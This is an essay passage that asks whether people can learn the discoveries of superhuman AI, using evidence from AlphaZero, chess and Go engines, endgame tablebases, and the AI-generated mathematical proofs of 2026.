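In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on another square, where it tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the natural square. This apparently pointless detour matters because the pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed after castling. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.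 The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

That explanation covers why the sacrifice works and when it would fail, and understanding, as the term is used here, requires both. But the explanation comes from Schut and colleagues and applies to only one puzzle. They admit that it may be unclear what this puzzle has in common with another for the same concept, so they can explain the examples better than the concept itself.

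### Limits of the experiment

Only four players took part, and Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They describe no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Such a group might also have improved if the second set was easier, or if the players had realised that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities but think the second is less likely for world-class players, who routinely look for hidden ideas anyway.

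The statistics also look weaker than reported. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (roughly, how far chance might move the average) of 0.12. But the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, which vary too much for a standard error that small. The usual formula gives at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not just luck.

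The filter for teachability matters more to the dispute about superintelligence. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a less trained AlphaZero could learn from examples, so their study can't show that everything AlphaZero has learned is teachable. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, but these were not necessarily unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their choice of student, which had to be bad at the concept to begin with, so they may have discarded many concepts because the student had already learned them.

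A concept could also pass the filter and still be impossible for people to learn, because the student was the same kind of program as its teacher. The grandmasters failed to improve on five concepts, but this is weak evidence that people can't learn them, because each grandmaster had four worked examples per concept, limited time and no teacher to question.

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and the paper's code is public.

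### Whether players improved alongside engines

If people can learn from engines, those who grew up with them should play better than earlier generations. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared the moves of world champions and their opponents with an engine's choices in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*. The data covered more than 24,000 games between 1890 and 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020). Players' moves improved throughout the 20th century, and improved faster in the 1990s, when home computers became powerful enough to run strong engines.

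Stafford points out that the acceleration appears among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with engines at home. This fits the idea that engines taught them something. But the internet also gave these players huge collections of games and strong human opponents, so engines may explain only part of the acceleration.

Bilalić and colleagues found a smaller improvement than Strittmatter and colleagues had when they analyzed 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021. They followed each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20, and top 20 over 65. Between 1995 and 2010, the top players' share of engine-approved moves rose by only about 2%, compared with over 8% in the earlier study. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's narrow focus on world champions and their opponents may explain the difference. In their data, the top players had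 no period of especially rapid improvement. The young players improved suddenly in about 1999, and the players over 65 in the mid-2010s, although the later jump may only reflect sparse data on older players in the early years.

The top players' accuracy rose along with the ratings of the best engines, with a correlation of 0.75. This doesn't show that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. A study by Gaessler and Piezunka, described by Bilalić and colleagues, is more informative. It compared West German players, who had access to chess computers in the 1980s, with Soviet players, who did not. The West Germans improved more, but only players weaker than the computers benefited.

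### Whether AlphaZero changed human chess

The forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* claims that AlphaZero "hasn't revolutionized human chess". In its view, players mainly learned to advance the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, a little more often, and to sacrifice pawns more willingly to restrict an opponent's pieces. AlphaZero also rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. The quality of moves in world championship matches improved gradually, with no sudden jump in the 2000s or 2010s.

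The essay seems to be right about playing strength. Bilalić and colleagues found no sign that engines based on neural networks had improved the top players' moves by 2021. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of faster games and the pandemic. The researchers suggest that the new engines made little difference because the old ones were already much stronger than any human.

Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020, and he began to sacrifice pieces more often for long-term advantages. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), argue that he adopted new ideas from AlphaZero. The blogger who posted the abstract accepts that AlphaZero provided a few new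 ideas, but thinks they improved play much less than the internet did by helping to find more good players. By engine measures, Carlsen's moves during the unbeaten run were among his best, but not quite as good as in 2012 and 2013.

These views are compatible, because a player can learn a new idea without winning more games. Stockfish may rate a long-term sacrifice and a quiet move as equally good, so a player who switches from one to the other will look no more accurate. The understanding definition depends on whether anyone came to understand the idea. Carlsen's account is some evidence that he did, though people often overestimate their own understanding, and the engine measures can't show whether he understood it.

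#### Openings that players memorise

The essay's claim looks weaker for openings. Doknjas writes in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* that disagreements between older engines and neural-network engines have led to major advances in all the popular openings. One approach against the Grünfeld Defence, a well-known opening for Black, became much more popular from 2019, when top players began using the new engines widely.

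But openings are also where players can most easily copy without understanding. A professional can find a strong move with an engine, memorise the replies and play the whole sequence in a tournament months later. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings on an online chess platform fell as players used more AI analysis. Copying could explain these findings, but players who had understood the same things might also start to play alike.

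Bilalić and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game for this reason, but top players often prepare further than that. The new puzzles in the grandmaster experiment were a better safeguard, since nobody could have memorised the answers during the lesson.

### Go after AlphaGo

Much more evidence about memorisation comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and a free program based on similar technology followed in 2017. Go players suddenly had a lot to learn. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best earlier program had a rating of about 2000, the best human almost 4000 and AlphaZero over 5000. Chess players had no comparable shock because their engines were already well ahead of humans.

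*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo.

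Professional players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, it was only about 0.1 points worse.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the 20th also improved, and by that point 99% of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent deviated from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

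These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised long sequences from the start of the game. They could still have memorised standard sequences for one corner, which Go players learn and can use when the rest of the board is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also still be its second choice. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and an AlphaGo-like program choose the same move, and suggests that people are copying the program's solutions and passing them on. Some copying is likely, but it is hard to see how copying alone could produce better answers to so many unfamiliar positions.

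Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of professionals who were in the Korean army when the free program came out and had no access to it. These players, who were something close to a control group, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the program caused the improvement, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in understanding.

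#### A change in style

AI's effect on Go openings may have been smaller than players thought at the time. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found a burst of change in 2018 that was brief and modest by historical standards. Many traditional moves disappeared in the mid-20th century without any influence from computers, and no change on that scale followed AlphaGo.

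The rest of the game may have changed more. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 using a measure they call strategic tension. It is high when many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other, so that one move can affect several of them. They estimated it by repeatedly having KataGo add a stone at random and seeing which parts of the board changed hands together.

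Tension was fairly steady until about 2008, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and settled above its earlier level. Tension usually falls as players get stronger, so we would not expect ordinary improvement to raise it. Beginners create a lot of tension by getting into messy local fights, but modern professionals seem to leave more of the board unsettled on purpose, as the best programs do. A general habit like this is harder to explain by memorised moves.

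But AlphaGo can't have started the rise, because it didn't exist in 2008. Cerioli and colleagues note that an earlier program, Crazy Stone, had appeared by then. But Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone at about 2000 points, far below any top professional. It is doubtful that professionals learned much from it, so something else probably contributed to the rise.

### The gap that remains

People can therefore learn some of a machine's discoveries even when it is far stronger than every human. A chess engine that beats Carlsen a thousand times in a row may have made no discoveries that humans couldn't be taught, so the size of a machine's lead is poor evidence that it meets the understanding definition.

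Learning from engines has hardly reduced their lead over human players. Carlsen adopted some of AlphaZero's ideas and remained about 700 points behind Stockfish. Some of this gap exists because an engine examines far more positions than a person can and doesn't get tired, not because it has better ideas. Cerioli and colleagues found a similar limit in Go. People make more errors as unsettled fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while programs seem to keep their error rates low. Professionals may have understood why leaving fights unsettled is good but been unable to keep track of them all.

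The gap might also include concepts that no person could learn. Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters only concepts that had passed the teachability filter, so nobody has tried to teach people the ones that failed it.

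## Chess that nobody can explain, and whether chess is a fair precedent

Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters only concepts that had first passed a test of whether they could be taught. Endgame tables include moves that were never tested this way, and some of them make no sense even to grandmasters.

### How a computer builds an endgame table

Suppose the only pieces left are the two kings and White's queen. Allowing for symmetry, there are about 37,000 ways to arrange them. A computer can find the result of every one by working backwards:

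1. List every arrangement twice, once with each player to move, and mark those in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a marked position.
3. Mark a position with Black to move as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for White.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

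For example, White might have a king on c5 and a queen on g7 against Black's king on c8. White moves the king to c6, and Black can then move only to b8 or d8. In either case, the queen gives checkmate from the square directly in front of Black's king. The computer finds this win by working backward. It marks the two checkmates, then the positions one move before them, then the position in which both of Black's moves lead to those, and finally the starting position, as a win in two.

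The computer needs only the rules of chess for this, not ideas about strategy. A capture leads to a position in a smaller table, so people build the tables in order of size. According to Lichess' *Op1*, there are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Complete eight-piece tables are still far off, but in 2025 the chess site worked with the physicist Marc Bourzutschky to put a table of 1.3% of these positions online. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way, which make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

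### A win in 584 moves

Bourzutschky also found the longest known forced win (ChessBase, 2022). White has a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a queen and a pawn, and needs at least 584 moves. In a note reproduced in the forum thread *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?*, Bourzutschky explains that these moves lead either to checkmate or to a won seven-piece ending, and that two independent programs confirmed the result. In a tournament, Black could claim a draw long before the end, because the rules allow this after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

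The longest wins take 262 moves to reach checkmate with six pieces and 549 with seven. Some people had expected the longest win with eight pieces to take more than a thousand.

Wins like these look aimless. One chess writer took five positions from the 549-move win, about a hundred moves apart, and could not see that any was closer to checkmate than the others. Someone who understood the win should be able to put the positions in order.

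### Brute facts

In a forum post, davidmanheim suggested that people can mostly follow superhuman chess. The essayist Gwern replied that endgame tables are an exception, and that there may be nothing in them to follow. A knight fork is easy to explain because the knight attacks two pieces at once and the opponent can save only one, but a very long win may have no explanation except that every line of play happens to work out for White. Gwern called such wins brute facts. Even an arbitrarily intelligent mind probably couldn't understand them. The billionth digit of pi is similar, in that there is probably no reason for it beyond the calculation that produces it.

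davidmanheim answered that these wins come from exhaustive search and not from greater intelligence. The difference matters outside chess. The number of possible viruses or tiny machines is so large that even a superintelligence could not go through them all. If good designs turn up only through exhaustive search, a superintelligence won't find many of them. If they come from insights like AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, it might do things that people cannot understand.

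A third commenter wondered whether AI was too bad at modelling human minds to write a good textbook on these endings. There might be an elegant way to look at them that nobody has found yet.

Gwern's claim is about whether a result has an explanation, while davidmanheim's is about how the computer found it. A computer can find a result by exhaustive search that also has an explanation people can learn. In the ending with two bishops against a knight, for example, experts had believed since the 19th century that Black could often draw by setting up a particular defence, until a table showed that White wins anyway. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reports that the endgame scholar John Roycroft studied this ending and achieved "at least partial mastery" of it. Roycroft also described five phases in a sample win. In 1992 the grandmaster Jan Timman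 had to resume a game against Jonathan Speelman that could lead to the same ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with the help of published computer analysis and won.

So a better textbook seems plausible, at least for shorter wins. Michie and Hayes-Michie tried to go further with queen against two bishops, an ending they thought was even harder for people. They sent thirteen grandmasters a 71-move win and asked them to describe its phases. Only three replied, and all three asked for their comments to stay private. The researchers suspected that the problem had awed the rest. This is weak evidence that the ending is beyond human understanding, since grandmasters may ignore a letter for many reasons and a single line of play is a poor lesson.

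The same project aimed to build software that would find the concepts hidden in a table and teach them to experts. Its program CIGOL started with a much easier task, recognising illegal positions with two kings and a rook. A user gave it two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent". CIGOL had found a real concept that nobody had given it, but one much simpler than a textbook on a win in 584 moves would need.

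Nobody has proved that the 584-move win is a brute fact. A fairly short program can produce the whole table, so the win isn't random like a shuffled pack of cards, but the program takes an enormous number of steps. A person who follows the four steps above understands why we can trust the table but still has no idea why White's 300th move is good.

### A lookup table as a superintelligence

If the 584-move win is a brute fact, an endgame table is superintelligent under the simplest form of the understanding definition, although it only looks up positions and returns answers. A program that printed the billionth digit of pi would qualify too. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a parable in which God calculates a table for all 32 pieces. Such a table would play perfectly, but still only by looking up positions.

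The definition therefore has to exclude brute facts. davidmanheim's reply suggests excluding anything that a machine finds by exhaustive search, but this excludes too much. If a computer searched a trillion possible proofs and found one with a deep idea in it, the idea would be just as deep as if a mathematician had thought of it.

The more precise version of the definition repairs this better by requiring the machine itself to understand what it cannot teach. An endgame table fails every part of the test used so far. It gives a result and a distance to the end, but no reason. It can't apply anything to a new case, so if the rules changed to make stalemate a win, somebody would have to recompute the whole table. It also can't identify when its answers would fail, and some tables list positions as won even though the fifty-move rule makes them draws.

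Any other machine would also fail to grasp an explanation of a true brute fact, because there would be none. So the repair works even if nobody knows in advance which results are brute facts.

It is harder to tell whether a machine understands something when it can't explain it to us. For chess, we could test a program in several ways without requiring it to use words:

- Give it pairs of positions from a long win and ask which is closer to the end. The program should be allowed to look at only a hundred or so continuations, so that it cannot simply repeat the search.
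- Change a rule, give it a few examples, and see how quickly it adjusts.
- Train it on part of a table and test it on the rest, using positions in which the side with more pieces doesn't win. The complete seven-piece tables take up over 18 terabytes, so a program of one gigabyte that did well would have to be using patterns instead of stored answers.
- Have it teach a program with a different design, and check whether the student improves on positions that neither has seen.

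A program might pass these tests by using millions of small rules of thumb, each covering only a few positions. It would be hard to say whether that was understanding or just a compressed table. But if a program passed easily, and good teachers working with it still could not teach the idea to anyone, the program would be a serious candidate for superintelligence under the understanding definition. Nobody has shown that any chess program meets these conditions.

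This repair excludes the only real examples of incomprehensible chess. If Gwern is right, though, those examples never showed a difference between human minds and better ones. A brute fact is as opaque to a superintelligence as to us, and the table's only advantage is that it can store the answer.

### Positions that beginners judge better than Stockfish

An engine can also be far stronger than people while missing something that people understand. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but cannot break through a defense that chess players call a fortress. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Someone who has just learned the rules can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it looks far enough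 ahead to reach the fifty-move rule, and Leela Chess Zero does no better.

Chess engines can misjudge even positions that nobody designed to fool them. The essay's author and a friend once spent hours on an online puzzle and concluded that it was a draw. The engine at first gave a different evaluation, but this changed to a draw when they played through its moves one by one.

Even so, the essay points out that Stockfish "still kicks our ass", and argues that an AI might likewise win a fight for control of the future without being better than people at everything. This is the same point as Smith's bet about today's AI, but Stockfish is a better example.

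A commenter objected that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have not made them a priority. The developers accept a change only if it does not make the engine worse in a long series of games against itself, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. A slightly weaker version of Stockfish could probably handle them. The author agreed that this problem might be fixable, but thought engines have a deeper flaw, because they evaluate a position piecemeal while people see it as a whole. Some composed puzzles have solutions hundreds of moves long in which every move is forced. People can see the idea, while an engine fails because there are too many branches to search.

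Another commenter thought the title was overblown, and "dominant doesn't mean perfect" might have been fairer. The essay requires a chess superintelligence to understand the game better than all humans in *all* situations, which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all". But the fortress is still useful, because it has a short explanation that beginners can give and Stockfish's evaluation misses. Engines can also miss wins recorded in the tables. ChessBase describes an eight-piece position in which an engine running at full power finds only a slight advantage, although a table shows that Black is winning.

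### Playing without a queen or a rook

Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, give the weaker player a more concrete sense of the gap in strength than ratings do. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master, the title below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played quickly and handled up to a dozen games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The project estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook, and with one rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, if it gives up a knight. The second estimate is rougher because the event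 included only two games at knight odds, both of which Leela won.

People do much worse with less time. In games with three minutes a side and two extra seconds a move, Leela started without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50 and scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong player to beat Leela over 30 fast games in which it started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, eventually won by 20 points to 14 after losing the first day.

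These results measure skill at odds games, which is slightly different from ordinary strength. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler points out that creating and maintaining tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves. Leela would presumably lose every game it started without a rook if its opponent played perfectly, so it has to steer towards positions in which people go wrong. God's table in the parable might do worse than Leela here, because if every move loses against perfect play, the table doesn't show which one a human would find hardest to answer.

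How people lose these games matters more for the understanding definition. Leela won in Jerusalem with complicated tactics that masters can usually spot if they have enough time, but it creates so many of these problems that its opponents eventually overlook one. No human won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with over 90%. So a player can lose to a machine that started a rook down and understand afterwards exactly what went wrong.

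### How the definitions apply to four machines

The table applies both definitions to a pocket calculator and three kinds of chess program. The understanding definition has two columns because the answer may depend on whether brute facts count.

| Machine | Capability definition | Understanding definition, brute facts count | Understanding definition, machine must understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No, too narrow | No, people can learn to do its sums on paper | No |
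| Endgame table | No, too narrow | Yes, if its longest wins have no explanation | No |
| Stockfish | No, too narrow | Probably, since some of its best moves may be correct only because of a huge calculation | No known case |
| AlphaZero | No, too narrow | Probably, for the same reason | Unknown, since some of its concepts may be unteachable |

The middle column is hard to accept because it ranks an endgame table above any machine whose discoveries people can learn, including the one that did a century of science in a year. In the last column, only the answer for AlphaZero is in real doubt, because its network seems to contain concepts and nobody has tried to teach people most of them. If we also required a superintelligence to meet the capability definition, the answer would be "no" in every row.

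### Whether chess is a fair precedent

People have been learning from superior machines for longer in chess than in any other field. Elo ratings show clearly how far ahead the machines are, and professional players are unusually willing to learn from them because their income depends on it. Players have learned a good deal from these machines. If people could learn nothing from machines far better than they are, we would expect to see that in chess.

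Chess is much weaker evidence that *all* of a machine's discoveries will be teachable. Every player knows the complete rules, and a new idea is still about the same pieces on the same 64 squares. A student may have to see them differently but never needs a concept as foreign as the electron would be to McGinn's monkey. Outside chess, a machine may not have to keep to the rules that people have in mind. Gwern pointed out that chess in the real world is always some particular board or piece of software. A machine playing on a computer might make a few odd moves that trigger a bug in the program and win at once. People could probably understand the trick afterwards, but a lifetime of studying chess would not have prepared them for it.

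The board's small size is a weaker objection. A player can take in the whole position at a glance, which isn't true of a cell or an economy. But the Go board is much larger, and professionals learned from machines at Go too.

Fast feedback probably matters more. A player who has misunderstood an engine's idea can test their version against the engine and see it fail within seconds. davidmanheim gives the example of a treatment for ageing, whose long-term effects might take decades to show up in a trial. A student who misunderstood why it worked could believe the wrong explanation for most of a career.

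Chess is also only one skill, and no chess idea requires as much preparation as a discovery that combines several fields might. A student might have to master chemistry, immunology and statistics before starting to learn a discovery that combined them, and mastering all three would take much of a human lifetime.

Chess is an easy case for human learners in these respects, but it is a hard one in others. Engines give moves and numbers without explaining them. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment had to work out each idea from examples, whereas a future machine might write a textbook and answer questions about it. Players also have little reason to study a win that takes hundreds of moves, because the fifty-move rule makes it useless in a tournament, so they may have learned less than they could have.

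Chess may also contain more facts with no deeper explanation than science does. Scientists have often found that a few laws explain many observations, but there is no particular reason for the rules of a board game to produce endings with neat explanations. So the 584-move win doesn't show that a superintelligent scientist's discoveries would be equally hard to understand.

Chess is therefore good evidence that a machine can be much stronger than people and still play in ways they can understand. It doesn't help much in judging whether people could learn everything a general machine might find. Mathematics is a better test, because a proof can depend on concepts that are new to all its readers.

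## Whether mathematicians can understand the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics is more open-ended than chess, and Lean separates checking from understanding more cleanly than anything in chess does. In most fields, people become confident in a result partly by understanding it, so a result that nobody understood would remain in doubt. But a computer can fully check a proof written in Lean even if nobody has read it.

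*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about such proofs. He asks whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean's core. Only the first question requires a person to understand any mathematics, and they need to understand only the statement, not the proof.

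### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture is about a puzzle in which everyone in a large network must wear one of many colours. Each link between two people has a rule that pairs the colours off, so one person's colour determines the other's. If some solution obeys every rule, it is easy to find. We pick a colour for one person, follow the links to work out everyone else's, and start again with another colour if we reach a contradiction. But if the best solution breaks 1% of the rules, following the links will soon take us through one of those rules, and we won't know which one it was.

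The theorem is that, with enough colours, no fast algorithm can distinguish puzzles whose best solution obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles whose best solution obeys only 1%, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists don't believe.) As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, even a poor approximate solution to such problems can be extremely hard to find.

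Many other results depend on this one. In the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard*, the computer scientist Avi Wigderson calls the conjecture an "anchor" for an enormous number of approximation problems. A new example concerns MAX SAT, in which we get a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and try to satisfy as many as possible. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always satisfy at least 7/8 as many conditions as the best solution does.

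#### First reactions

Some experts were well prepared to read the proof. Quanta Magazine describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as her husband, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, had known her (Aaronson, 2026). Yet in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, Aaronson wrote that no human seemed to have understood "just about *any*" of the new proofs.

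Some of her complaints were about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it could be used despite known impossibility results, and many citations were irrelevant. She called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

Other complaints were about the mathematics. Proofs in this area usually turn each possible answer, such as a colour, into a long string of bits called a codeword, and then need a test that reads only a few of those bits. Genuine codewords should nearly always pass (completeness), and strings that resemble no codeword should usually fail (soundness). Researchers already had several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz said that the AI proof instead used a bizarre new, recursively constructed code, which she called "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof using a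 more natural code.

She also asked OpenAI's model Astra to state the completeness and soundness of the new test, and it did so by combining claims scattered throughout the paper. So the paper already contained at least some of what she was missing.

#### What experts have worked out since

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to look for new ideas in 38 of the 372 families. In the Unique Games proof, Xie identifies one main new device, a "latent alphabet gadget", which encodes each answer in a much larger space and adds random noise. The noise rarely changes what an honest decoder reads, but a large class of linear functions can detect it. A theorem that people had already proved then applies unchanged. If this is right, much of the proof's strangeness is in one component. Xie's claim that the gadget is new is provisional, because it depends on an AI's reading and a limited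 search of earlier work.

Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same and expects people to produce readable and enlightening versions eventually.

On 1 December, eight weeks after the release, Brakensiek and colleagues were still marking which of their results depended on the conjecture, because they knew of nobody who had independently verified the proof. Although Lean had already confirmed that the theorem was true, their caution suggests that the argument was still unfamiliar even to people who work on closely related problems. They could still use the theorem, because doing so requires only its statement.

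### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is roughly the claim that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. So far people have found this proof at least as hard to follow as the Unique Games one, even though a mathematician had guided the work for months.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without an ordinary paper, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The announcement included a sketch of the argument, but one expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version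 was about 60,000 pages long, that Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 pages was a joke, and that Alpöge thought most of the text was probably unnecessary. At the earlier rate of an hour a page, 60,000 pages would take about 20 years to read.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also made an edition of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be more readable.

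The overall plan is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. According to the hypothesis, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

1. Prove an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers, which holds throughout ranges of arbitrarily large numbers.
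2. Show that any zero to the right of the line would eventually make the sums break this limit, so there are none.
3. Use the function's symmetry to rule out zeros to the left of the line as well.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which needs chains of about √*x* operations called theta lifts to control the sums up to *x*.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, but it is still incomplete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader could therefore learn why the limit on the sums implies the hypothesis, but not yet why the limit holds.

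Even a well-written account would demand a lot of its readers. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Torres also reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Many mathematicians want to learn them. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss the proof.

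It is also too early to say how original the proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prized the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes this remark but says the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains either.

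### VP ≠ VNP and some easier cases

Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The theorem is about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both have a huge number of terms, but shortcuts make the determinant quick to calculate. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

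Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations for an *n* × *n* grid must grow at least as fast as exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c* > 0. The polynomial *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) is log *n* multiplied by (log *n*)^(1/3), which keeps growing, the bound eventually exceeds *n*^*k* for every fixed *k*. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

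A day after the release, Aaronson could outline both arguments, though he stressed how little he understood. They seem to begin with a difficult way of compressing calculations and end with diagonalisation, a method from the 19th century. Diagonalisation shows that a list is incomplete by constructing something that differs from the first item in the first place, from the second item in the second place, and so on. Aaronson could see how this might avoid one known barrier to such proofs, but couldn't yet explain how it avoided another. By the test used here, he could partly explain the method but couldn't yet say where it would fail.

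Anthropic's December counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with distances and angles like those of ordinary geometry) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The proof won't take anyone 20 years to read, although short proofs can still be hard to understand, as Zagier's shows.

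AI proofs seem easiest to understand when mathematicians work on the ideas before publishing them. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song recently posted a faster method for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a network. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas and that they then verified the argument and worked to simplify and clarify it. Anthropic also had two of its mathematicians examine an earlier result by Claude about the zeta function and work out how it related to previous research.

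Some AI output has been familiar from the start. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney says its output "really resembles how I work".

### New, badly written or beyond people

A proof that nobody understands may be badly written, or it may simply be new. Experts took about three years to work through Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example. A proof would help a machine meet the understanding definition only if it contained something that no person could learn.

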